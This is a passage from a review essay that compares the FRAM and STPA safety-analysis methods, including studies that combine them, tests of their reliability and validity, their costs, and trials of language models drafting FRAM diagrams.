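An average success rate would not be enough for such a model. Suppose two agents each complete 80% of their tasks at the first attempt, and a reviewer spots every failure and asks for one more try. The first agent has an 80% chance of success on every attempt at any task, so the second try raises its total to 96%. The other always succeeds at the same 80 tasks in 100 and always fails at the rest, so its total stays at 80% despite twenty retries. To tell these agents apart, an analyst needs results from repeated attempts at each task, like those Rabanser and colleagues collected.

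## Comparisons and combinations with STPA and other methods

Even a FRAM model that includes real data may miss a danger that another method would reveal. Researchers can check for this by applying both methods to the same case, but few have done so. *Comparative Analysis of STPA and FRAM* (Demmer, Tecklenburg et al., 2025) discusses five earlier studies that compared or combined FRAM with a method based on STAMP, and adds a new comparison.

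### Accidents analysed with both methods

Three of the five studies analyze past accidents. Demmer and colleagues say that these studies used STPA, but their titles name only STAMP, the underlying accident model. According to *Systems Thinking Accident Analysis Models* (2022), a literature review, analysts usually use STPA for hazards and CAST for accidents. Anyone who studies an accident already knows which hazard led to the loss, so these studies provide little evidence about whether STPA would have found that hazard in advance.

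Yousefi and colleagues (2019) applied AcciMap, FRAM and STAMP to a refinery accident. According to Demmer and colleagues, the main difference was that the STAMP-based analysis arranged the controllers in a hierarchy, while FRAM gave a broader view of the effects that followed. Their summary describes the shape of the two diagrams more than what the analysts learned from them.

*Systemic approaches to incident analysis in coal mines* (Qiao, Li and Liu, 2019) applied STAMP, FRAM and the simpler "2–4" accident model to eight mine accidents. All three methods identified the main causes given in the official reports, along with some new ones. STAMP and FRAM gave more comprehensive results but were more complicated to use, so Qiao and colleagues recommend them for small numbers of complex accidents and the "2–4" model for large numbers of accidents. Demmer and colleagues add that the study found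 the STAMP-based analysis more comprehensive than FRAM, although FRAM's diagrams made its results easier to understand.

The most detailed comparison concerns the American nuclear submarine USS Thresher, which sank during a deep-diving test in 1963 with 129 people aboard. *Uma proposta de modelo de gerenciamento da cultura de segurança* (Linhares, 2016) analysed the loss with both FRAM and STPA to draw lessons for Brazil's planned nuclear submarine. It calls the second method STPA, although the accident was more than fifty years old.

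His STAMP analysis covered everyone from the US Congress to the crew. It showed that shipyard managers knew of problems with joints in the seawater pipes but did not tell the Bureau of Ships, which supervised the work, and the bureau did not ask. The captain had raised concerns about 456 discrepancies found in dockside trials, but the shipyard pressed him not to delay the sea trials. Only the captain had explicit responsibility for the submarine's safety.

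In the FRAM analysis, Linhares concluded that one function had varied too little. The Bureau of Ships kept using its existing engineering standards without reviewing whether they suited a submarine with the Thresher's new technology. This result is unusual and useful because FRAM analysts more often look for too much variability. But his STAMP diagrams also include the adequacy of engineering standards, so STAMP could have led him to the same conclusion.

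FRAM also took a lot of work. The model was so large that Linhares used a separate ranking tool to find the functions with the most influence on others. To keep the analysis manageable, he treated the allocation of shipyard workers as a stable background function, although he knew it had varied. He acknowledged that this was an example of Hollnagel's efficiency-thoroughness trade-off.

Linhares judged the methods complementary. STAMP helped him find unclear responsibilities and missing controls, while FRAM helped him see how functions affected each other regardless of who was in charge of them. *The phased application of STAMP, FRAM and RAG* (De Linhares, Maia and Ferreira Frutuoso e Melo, 2021) compares earlier STAMP and FRAM analyses of an accident with the Resilience Assessment Grid (RAG), a set of questions about an organisation's ability to respond, monitor, learn and anticipate. It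 recommends using all three at different phases of a system's life.

### A shared river and its canals

Demmer and colleagues avoided hindsight by choosing a system with no accident to explain, a published mathematical model of people who share a natural resource such as a river. The users pay fees to an organisation that maintains the canals or other infrastructure. If maintenance is poor, users harvest less, and if they earn too little, they may leave. One author analysed the model with FRAM and another with STPA, and they compared their analyses only after finishing.

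The FRAM analysis described functions such as using the resource and deciding to develop it, and covered what would happen if each increased or decreased. Stronger political will, for example, could speed up access to the resource, while weaker political will could end the project. The STPA analysis identified three control loops and how each could fail. One danger was a spiral in which neglected infrastructure made the users less productive, which discouraged further investment until the arrangement collapsed.

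Demmer and colleagues concluded that STPA and FRAM led to similar findings and that neither was preferable. They suggested using STPA first to prevent foreseeable hazards, then FRAM to study how the system copes with disruptions that nobody can prevent.

They were particularly interested in delays and found that neither diagram shows them clearly. A FRAM user has to know beforehand what happens when something is late. They also say, incorrectly, that STPA's search for unsafe control actions does not explicitly consider missing or delayed commands. Both are standard categories in that search.

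The FRAM analysis was also incomplete, because it left out the method's two most distinctive features. It stopped before working out how several variations combine, and its author relied on a published description without asking anyone how they managed a real river. The study therefore compares simplified versions of both methods.

The table summarises the four comparisons. Its third and fourth columns list the findings that the studies credited to each method, though other analysts might have reached the same findings with the other method.

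| Case | Analysts | Credited to FRAM | Credited to STAMP or STPA | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refinery accident (Yousefi and colleagues) | One team | Broader view of later effects | Hierarchy of controllers | Different emphasis |
| Eight coal mine accidents (Qiao and colleagues) | One team | Clearer diagrams | More comprehensive results | Both suit a few complex accidents |
| Loss of the Thresher (Linhares) | One person | Engineering standards not reviewed | Safety responsibilities unclear | Use both |
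| Shared resource (Demmer and colleagues) | One author for each method | Effect of political will | Users leave if they earn too little | Use STPA, then FRAM |

### Why the comparisons prove little

The University of York's guidance on autonomous infusion pumps argues that any comparison of methods is confounded, meaning that something other than the methods could explain the results. If the same person uses both methods, they bring what they learned about the case from the first to the second. Linhares's dissertation shows how easily this happens. In the part on STAMP, he observes that everyone was following normal practice and explains their behaviour with Hollnagel's efficiency-thoroughness trade-off, so the passage could be mistaken for the FRAM analysis.

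Using different people for each method removes that problem, but two analysts would produce different results even with the same method. In Demmer and colleagues' comparison, the author who used FRAM mentioned political will and the author who used STPA did not. That difference could have come from the methods or from the authors' interests.

Informants can also supply insights that neither method prompted. This may have happened in Herrera and Woltjer's study of the Oslo approach, since they interviewed people for the FRAM analysis but built the STEP chart from the incident report.

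A Brazilian study of an oil spill, *Verificação da influência do comportamento humano nas causas de um acidente*, has a related weakness. After a storage tank overflowed, an investigation using a fault tree held the operators responsible. The study reanalysed the accident with FRAM and drew attention to the human factors that had influenced the operators. But it began from an industry recommendation that investigators should not stop at human error, and a team using a fault tree could have followed the same recommendation by adding branches for the reasons behind the operators' actions. The second investigation may have been better because it looked for those reasons, rather than because it used FRAM.

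The York guidance suggests comparing the methods' theories and concepts instead. This is a reasonable way to predict what each method will emphasise, but the predictions still need testing.

### A fairer test

A fair test of STPA against FRAM would need many teams, though a start would be to give one team per method equal time and information and compare their predictions with later incidents. Suppose a hospital is about to introduce an AI tool, and teams using either method find 12 of the tool's 20 real hazards on average, with a standard deviation of three. One FRAM team and one STPA team would differ by four or more hazards about a third of the time, even though the methods were equally good. With ten teams per method, the averages would differ by four or more in fewer than one in 100 tests.

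The researchers would assign teams to a method at random and train them all for the same length of time. A third group would use no formal method, to show how much people can find just by talking to staff and thinking carefully.

Interviews are hard to standardise because choosing what to ask is part of each method. Each team could ask its own questions of staff who had agreed on the facts in advance and would answer only what they were asked. The researchers would record which question led to each finding. The interviews would be less natural, but the researchers could tell which findings came from the method's questions rather than from details the staff happened to mention.

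Afterwards, someone would rewrite the findings without terms such as "coupling" or "unsafe control action" and merge the duplicates. Judges who did not know which method produced each finding would decide whether it was plausible and specific enough to act on. The researchers would also count false alarms, since a team could find nearly every hazard by listing hundreds of possibilities.

Earlier studies have used parts of this design. *Systems-based accident analysis methods* (2012) had separate analysts use AcciMap, STAMP and HFACS, a method for classifying human factors in accidents. McCormack and colleagues gave FRAM, STPA and two other methods to different analysts and compared their results with a benchmark analysis of a hazardous manual task. A benchmark makes scoring easier, but scoring against it can penalise an analyst for finding something real that it omits.

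### STPA's questions applied to FRAM functions

Some researchers have combined the two methods. Toda, Matsubara and Takada (2018), in *FRAM/STPA*, thought that FRAM could identify a function that varied but did not make clear how to make the system safe. Leveson made a similar complaint two years later when she said that FRAM lacked an analysis. Toda and colleagues' solution was to take the guide words that STPA analysts apply to commands and apply them to every aspect of every FRAM function:

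1. **Build the model.** Analysts describe what the system must do without choosing specific hardware or software, which keeps the model small.
2. **Apply the guide words.** For each aspect, they ask what would happen if it were missing, present when it should not be, mistimed or of the wrong duration. They skip combinations that make no sense.
3. **Trace the influence.** They describe the effect of each deviation on the function itself (local influence) and on the whole system (global influence).
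4. **Rate the severity.** They give a dangerous result 9 points, an unfavourable one 5, and the mildest 1.

Their first case was an automatic railway crossing. When a sensor detects an approaching train, the alarm sounds and the gate comes down. When another sensor detects that the train has passed, the gate rises. If a second train approaches while the gate is already closing, the system masks a sensor, temporarily ignoring its signal, so that the two sequences do not interfere. One deviation for the function that starts the alarm is an input that arrives too late. The local effect is that the alarm starts late, and the global effect is that the train reaches the crossing before the alarm sounds, so the severity is 9.

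Toda and colleagues' slides compare this analysis with an ordinary STPA of the same crossing, using a control model from an introductory Japanese book. The combined method produced 87 entries, 48 of them rated dangerous, while STPA produced 16. Of the 87, 53 were new and 34 were similar to STPA's findings. The combined method missed two of STPA's hazards.

These totals make the combined method look better than it is, because a table with more boxes will usually contain more entries. The STPA model had four commands, and applying four guide words to each gives 16 boxes, which is also the number of hazards STPA found. The FRAM tables cover six functions, so with six aspects and four guide words they could have up to 144 boxes.

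Many of the entries also repeat one another, as noted in the slides. A late input to the alarm function, a late output and a late time limit are listed separately, although in all three cases the train arrives before the alarm sounds. The 34 similar entries correspond to 14 STPA hazards, or about 2.4 entries per hazard. If the 53 new entries were equally repetitive, they would represent about 22 distinct hazards. This would still be a worthwhile addition, but much smaller than the number of entries implies.

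STPA might also have found these problems. Toda and colleagues say that it missed the late alarm because the delay occurs inside a component, while STPA examines commands and feedback between components. But "the controller starts the alarm too late" is a typical unsafe control action, and an analyst looking for its causes would soon think of slow processing.

The two hazards that the combined method missed both involve confusing one sensor with another. If the controller masks the wrong sensor, the crossing may not respond to a train. If it unmasks the wrong one, the sequences for two trains may overlap. The FRAM model was not detailed enough to distinguish between the sensors. Toda and colleagues therefore recommend their method for early design, before engineers have chosen the components, and a method such as STPA afterwards.

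### Changing lanes

STPA's guide words cover timing well, but FRAM analysts also consider how precise an output is. Toda and colleagues added the guide words "too much" and "too little" to cover precision, and tried them on a model of an autonomous car changing lanes. The model's six functions are checking the car's position, considering the objects around it, finding an empty space, planning the change, adjusting speed and angle, and readjusting them.

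If the car overestimates the space, it may make a dangerous lane change, which the researchers rated 9. If it underestimates the space, it stays in its lane, which they rated 5. They also gave a 9 to both turning too sharply and turning too gently. The new guide words are useful here because a car could judge a gap at the right moment and still get its size wrong.

According to the slides, designers also need to know how large an error can be before it becomes unacceptable. Overestimating a gap by ten centimetres may not matter, while overestimating it by five metres could cause a crash. The analysis describes only large errors, and Toda and colleagues left smaller ones for future work.

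They also left out the combined effects of several variations, which are the subject of FRAM's principle of functional resonance. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a train travelling at 90 km/h takes 30 seconds to get from the sensor to the crossing, and the system needs 25 seconds to warn people and close the gate, leaving five seconds to spare. One day, the sensor, the controller and the gate each take two seconds longer than usual. Any two of these delays would be harmless, but all three add up to six seconds, so the train arrives before the gate has closed.

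An analyst who considered each two-second delay separately would give all three the lowest severity. Checking combinations by hand would take far too long, since 87 entries form 3,741 pairs and 105,995 groups of three. An STPA team could avoid the problem by requiring only that the gate close within 30 seconds of the train reaching the sensor. Engineers could then divide the 30 seconds among the components without predicting which delays would coincide. This works better than searching for resonance when engineers can specify and measure a machine's timing.

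The combined method therefore loses much of FRAM's concern with normal work. Toda and colleagues describe their entries as deviations from a model of ideal functions, which is close to work-as-imagined. The cases contain little work of any other kind, because machines perform all the functions in the results for the crossing and the lane change concerns a self-driving car. With "too much" and "too little" added, the procedure resembles a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), an older method from the chemical industry in which a team applies guide words such as "more", "less" and "late" to a design. A HAZOP team might have produced much the same tables, though that does not make the combined method a bad one.

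### Combinations with FMEA and fault trees

*A Review of the Application of FRAM and STAMP Approaches* (Mofidi Naeini and Nadeau, 2022) found 59 papers that combined FRAM or STAMP with another approach. Of these, 33 started from FRAM, often adding numerical methods such as fuzzy logic and Monte Carlo simulation. The other 26 started from STAMP, mostly in the form of STPA. Only Toda and colleagues had combined FRAM with STAMP.

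The review concludes that combinations are more effective than single methods. Its evidence comes largely from the papers that proposed the combinations, in which researchers tested their own ideas on cases they had chosen. They would have had little reason to publish a combination that added nothing. Mofidi Naeini and Nadeau themselves say that the combinations need testing in other contexts.

In one example from the review, Thapaliya and Kwon in 2017 combined STPA with HAZOP, failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) and fault trees to study a metro's train control system. In an FMEA, analysts list the ways each component can fail and the consequences of each failure. Thapaliya and Kwon found the combination more comprehensive than the separate methods.

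The railway crossing shows how these methods could support each other. In an FMEA, engineers would consider a sensor that stops working or a gate that jams. STPA would add cases in which every component works but the controller masks the wrong sensor. A fault tree could then place both kinds of cause under one event, "the train arrives while the gate is open". This would merge Toda and colleagues' repeated entries about a late alarm into one branch. If engineers knew how often each cause occurred, they could also estimate how often the event would occur. But none of these methods would require them to watch how people use the crossing.

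Researchers have also combined FRAM with methods that look for failure more directly. In 2017, Jensen and Aven studied a lifting operation using FRAM and Anticipatory Failure Determination, in which analysts try to invent ways to make a system fail. This combination could keep more of FRAM's purpose than a list of guide words does, because analysts who know which habits normally keep a lift safe can ask what would happen if those habits disappeared. Combining methods can take considerable extra effort, though. According to the review, Li and colleagues found more contributing factors when they combined FRAM with a classification of accident causes, but the combined method was more complicated to use than either one alone.

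### Keeping normal work in a combined analysis

Demmer and colleagues would use STPA before FRAM, while Toda and colleagues would start with a FRAM model and use STPA once the components are known. Starting with STPA makes sense for machinery that nobody operates yet, because there is no normal work to observe. If people already do the work, it is better to learn how they do it first, so that the control structure includes informal controls as well as official ones.

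A combined analysis of the railway crossing could begin with observations of how people use it. With the sensor in the same place, a goods train travelling at 15 km/h would take three minutes to arrive, six times as long as the fast train. People who live nearby might learn that they usually have plenty of time after the gate closes, and some might start walking around it, on most days without harm. Analysts who applied "too early" to the gate would probably give it a mild rating, since a closed gate seems safe.

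FRAM would contribute the function "cross the railway", with people's expectation of a long wait as one of its controls. STPA would contribute the hazard, a person on the track when a train arrives, and a way to turn the observation into a requirement. The engineers could make the system measure each train's speed and close the gate later for slow ones, so the wait was always about 30 seconds. They would have to return some months later to see whether people had stopped walking around the gate.

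## Tests of reliability, validity and cost

A comparison between FRAM and STPA means little if a second team using the same methods would get different results. A method is reliable if different analysts, or the same analyst on another occasion, get similar results from it. A model is valid if it matches the work it describes well enough for its purpose. Reliable results can still be wrong, for example if every analyst interviews the same misinformed manager.

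### Whether a second analyst would build the same model

Nobody rebuilt the Munich overtaking model to check whether the same 285 functions would result. Grabbe and his colleagues decided against this test because they thought that two users were unlikely to produce matching models, and that one user might not produce the same model twice. They attributed this to FRAM's lack of an explicit standard for how much detail to include. They argued that analysts can make a model more reliable by combining interviews, documents, observations and simulations, but cannot prove that it is reliable.

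The expectation of a poor result is a good reason to run the test. Some differences between models would be harmless, such as one analyst splitting "read image" into three functions. It would matter much more if only one analyst discovered that the X-ray department sometimes has a single radiologist. Grabbe and his colleagues recommend repeating the analysis with small FRAM models, which would take far less work.

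Work at a Dutch hospital suggests how much a FRAM model can depend on what the analyst asks. In *Formal responsibility and task execution*, Luijcks, Bazuin and colleagues (2026) revisited an existing model of how staff manage anticoagulants (drugs that prevent blood clots) around the time of surgery. They asked eight professionals who was formally responsible for each task and who carried it out. The model of everyday work gained two functions, and its roles increased from eight to thirteen. This was not a reliability test, because several of the same researchers worked on both versions and were looking for delegated tasks the second time. But the original analysis had missed five roles even though it followed the standard guidelines.

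Researchers have tested STPA more directly. Grabbe cites a comparison in which participants applied STPA and two other risk assessment methods on two separate occasions. All three methods had weak to moderate reliability and validity, with no statistically significant differences between them. Participants identified the most risks with STPA, but this does not necessarily mean its results were more accurate.

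The results for accident analysis are similar. In *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods*, Hulme, Stanton and colleagues compared the STAMP-based CAST with AcciMap and AcciNet and found no meaningful differences in how consistently people used them. In *Are accident analysis methods fit for purpose?*, they tested whether the same three methods gave accurate results and concluded that the methods need more research before people can use them with confidence. FRAM has no comparable figures, so nobody can say whether it is more or less reliable than STPA.

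### A test in a driving simulator

The Munich researchers tested whether some of their model's couplings matched what drivers do. Forty people each drove nine versions of an overtaking manoeuvre in a simulator, and half the people had a time limit. In some versions, the lead car weaved and braked abruptly. In others, the oncoming cars drove at 120 km/h instead of 100, which shortened the gaps between them.

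The model predicted which of the overtaking driver's functions each change would affect. The researchers checked 28 functions for the lead car and 15 for the oncoming cars, using driving data for some and the drivers' own ratings for the rest. The table shows how often the model correctly predicted whether a function would change. The researchers considered 70% accuracy sufficient.

| Conditions | Erratic lead car | Faster oncoming cars |
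|---|---|---|
| Clear weather | 79% | 53% |
| Truck in front | 75% | 27% |
| Rain and fog | 64% | 53% |
| Clear weather, time limit | 79% | 47% |
| Truck in front, time limit | 79% | 67% |
| Rain and fog, time limit | 68% | 53% |

The 79% score in the first row is less impressive than it looks, because predicting that every function would change would have scored 96%. In that test, 27 of the 28 functions changed, including all five that had been modelled as unaffected.

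The researchers chose simple accuracy over a stricter measure, the Matthews correlation coefficient, partly because a high coefficient would be hard to achieve with such a broad model. The coefficient is 1 for perfect prediction and around 0 for guessing. The coefficient calculated from their results for clear weather without a time limit is −0.09 for the lead car and 0.05 for the oncoming cars.

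However, this may not have been a fair test of the model. Each person drove the normal version only once in each set of conditions, so the researchers could not measure how much a driver varies between identical drives. Instead, they based the normal range on a 95% confidence interval around the group average. With twenty drivers, such an interval usually extends only about half a standard deviation either side of the average. An ordinary difference between two drives could easily be larger than that and count as a change, which might explain why almost every function seemed to change.

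The test also covered only two of the model's 210 foreground functions and varied them one at a time, so it examined individual couplings rather than functional resonance. The researchers acknowledge that some couplings might have an effect only in combination and that testing every combination would be impractical.

The researchers concluded that the model's ability to predict was limited and that they would have to adapt it for other conditions. They identified 13 functions whose couplings needed correcting, but could not tell whether the fault lay with FRAM or with how they had used it. They now recommend using such tests to calibrate a model by correcting selected parts of it, but advise against using the results to decide whether to approve a safety-critical design.

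### What published studies report

FRAM analysts more often check a model by asking people who know the work whether it looks right. *Building a functional resonance analysis method (FRAM) in healthcare* (Luijcks, Bazuin and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 68 studies and found that only 40 had checked their diagrams with staff or other stakeholders. In 18 studies, at least two authors had analysed the data independently, but only one study mentioned measuring how closely its coders agreed.

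All 68 studies described the functions. Only 45 described how outputs could vary, 30 described how that variability could combine, and 28 discussed what to do about it. Twenty studies covered all four steps. These figures are generous because the reviewers counted a step as reported if a paper mentioned any aspect of it.

More than half of these studies do not report working out how variability combines, which makes Leveson's complaint that FRAM lacks an analysis more convincing in practice than in theory. Eight of them discussed consequences or improvements without reporting this step. Some researchers may have done the work without reporting it. Others wanted only to understand a process, and Luijcks and colleagues reasonably suggest that describing the functions may be enough for that.

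The studies were fairly well grounded in evidence. Fifty used more than one source of information, and the most common sources were interviews (55 studies), documents (34) and observations (29). But the studies used at least ten techniques to turn this information into functions, and they used "variability" in different senses. Some applied the word to differences in what staff did rather than in a function's output. Several studies concluded that time pressure was important but did not use the time aspect in their diagrams.

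Other researchers would find some of the models hard to check. The reviewers could not trace the couplings in nine of the 113 published diagrams. They also requested complete diagrams for six papers and received one.

The wider literature comes from a fairly small community. Patriarca and colleagues searched for work published up to August 2019 and narrowed 1,760 results to 193 documents by 355 authors. Thirteen of those authors contributed to 80 of the documents. Hollnagel co-wrote the review, and the six researchers who carried it out had used FRAM for more than eight years on average. They disclosed this experience, which probably helped them interpret the studies, but people who have spent years developing a method may judge it more favourably than outsiders would. A review of publications also cannot show how many teams tried FRAM and gave up.

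### The cost of a model

In *Using FRAM visualisations in quality improvement projects*, Luijcks, Visser and colleagues (2025) describe the work behind the original anticoagulant models. At each of two Dutch hospitals, they analysed guidelines, interviewed eight professionals, checked the diagrams in hour-long meetings and held two focus groups. At the first hospital, the focus groups alone took between 13 and 20 hours of clinicians' time. To keep the project manageable, the researchers cut its scope from twelve steps of care to six and then four. They did not attempt FRAM's later steps, so a full analysis would have taken longer.

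The clinicians found the diagrams confusing and needed a lot of explanation before they could comment. The researchers replaced the hexagons with a simpler picture that ran from left to right, keeping the couplings as grey lines. The clinicians used this version to suggest several improvements. For six weeks, the hospitals then tested a meeting about each patient's medication a week before surgery and an earlier telephone call to check which drugs the patient was taking. Staff at the first hospital were more positive about these changes than staff at the second.

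The project shows that a FRAM study can lead to changes that hospitals are able to try, but it is unclear whether FRAM was necessary, because no comparison team interviewed the same people and drew an ordinary flow chart. The project also gives no reason to think that STPA would have been cheaper, since an STPA team would have needed to talk to many of the same staff.

Larger models take much more effort. Grabbe and his colleagues weighed the effort of building and testing their model against its limited accuracy, and questioned whether it was useful for evaluating designs. They left open whether it was worth the effort as an aid to understanding.

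### Proposed remedies

Luijcks and colleagues suggest that researchers use the form from their healthcare review as a checklist to record which steps they carried out and how they derived functions from the data. In *A Standardised Reporting System for FRAM*, Slater proposes a reporting tool that he hopes would make FRAM more consistent and more widely used. Neither proposal includes a test of whether it improves analyses. A checklist would make missing steps obvious, but two analysts could fill it in correctly and still disagree about which functions matter.

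Another proposal for making diagrams less unwieldy is to combine FRAM with an abstraction hierarchy, which describes a system in layers, from its general purpose down to its physical parts. Grabbe cites work by Patriarca and two colleagues that does this. Readers could start with a few broad functions and expand only the ones they needed. The Dutch project supports the idea that staff contribute more when the picture is simpler, but it did not test layers. Layers could also hide important details. An upper layer for the X-ray department that showed only "take image", "interpret image" and "treat patient" would leave out the threshold.

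There is better evidence for pooling several people's work, although it comes from a different method. In *Testing the validity of the Networked Hazard Analysis and Risk Management System*, Dallat and Salmon found that individual participants performed poorly, but validity improved significantly when the researchers pooled their analyses. Experts also judged that some of the apparent false alarms might be real risks. FRAM teams could try having two analysts build separate models and then merging them. If each analyst independently found 60% of the important couplings, together they would find 84%. They would gain less if both had interviewed the same people.

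Language models could make a first draft easier to produce. Sujan, Slater and Crumpton tried this with Google's Bard and the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT in *How can large language models assist with a FRAM analysis?* (2024). They asked Bard to model emergency CT scans at an English hospital. It listed eight plausible functions but left out moving the patient from the emergency department to the scanner. It added three functions for this when an analyst pointed out the gap. Many aspects had no matching function to supply or use them, even after the analyst told Bard to fix this.

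Bard's account of variability focused on mistakes and failures to follow guidelines. It did not show that radiologists ordinarily have to choose between assessing new requests and finishing reports on earlier scans. Its suggestions for improvement were mostly clearer protocols and closer monitoring. When the researchers asked it to criticise its own model as an experienced radiographer would, its answer was better and included staff shortages, language barriers and frequent changes to scanning protocols.

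The researchers used ChatGPT to model aircraft movements on the ground at an airport, a subject they knew less well. They warn that analysts in this position may not notice what is missing. Their exploratory study did not measure accuracy or time saved. They also cite a study of ChatGPT and STPA, which concluded that the results might be inadequate without human intervention, so the problem is not specific to FRAM.

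Both programs are now several generations old. Current models would probably make fewer mistakes with FRAM's rules, and the FRAM Model Visualiser can already detect unmatched aspects. Analysts would still need to do fieldwork, because a language model can account for one hospital's radiologists often helping another department only if that information is in its data or someone supplies it. A model may also skew which possibilities analysts consider, as Carlucci and colleagues warned about their own study.

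Language models could also make FRAM appear more reliable than it is. Two teams that started from the same language model's draft might produce similar diagrams because both inherited the same omissions. A fair test would require the teams to work without a shared draft, or at least to record which functions came from the language model and which from staff.

### Asking questions and giving evidence

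People use FRAM for different purposes. Lounsbury, Pickup and colleagues examined how engineers, human factors specialists and health researchers use it to produce knowledge in *The functional resonance analysis method in healthcare*. Slater observes that analysts can use FRAM either to build a computer simulation or to write an account of how people experience their work. These uses call for different tests.

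Grabbe and his colleagues distinguish three kinds of validity. A method has construct validity if the theory behind it is sound. A model has content validity if people who know the work find it credible, and predictive validity if it correctly predicts the effects of a change. The researchers suggest that the first two may be enough for a model that helps people understand a system, but that a model used to evaluate a system also needs predictive validity. They infer FRAM's construct validity partly from its credibility among users, which is weak support because people can trust a method for years without testing it.

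For a model meant to provoke questions, content validity matters most. The best test of such a model is whether it leads people to important questions they would not have asked without it. Suppose the X-ray department's diagram makes someone ask what happens when a radiologist leaves at noon. The question is useful even if another analyst would have drawn the diagram differently. If the diagram contains a coupling that does not exist, staff can say so, and the mistake wastes a few minutes.

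A model cited as evidence of safety has to meet a higher standard. Its users need to know that another competent team would have found the same dangers and that the model predicts well under the conditions in which people will rely on it. An STPA cited for this purpose should meet the same standard, and the method's weak to moderate test results are a reason for caution. Numerical scores would not improve either analysis unless somebody had checked them against what happens in practice.

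It is especially risky to treat a missing coupling as evidence that two functions are independent. The overtaking model showed no link between the lead car and five of the driver's functions, yet all five seemed to change when the lead car drove erratically. Suppose a manager wants to stop radiographers from telephoning radiologists about patients who are struggling to breathe, because the calls interrupt the radiologists' reading and no function in the diagram depends on them. The manager should first have staff record the calls for a few weeks and count how often one led a radiologist to open an urgent image sooner.
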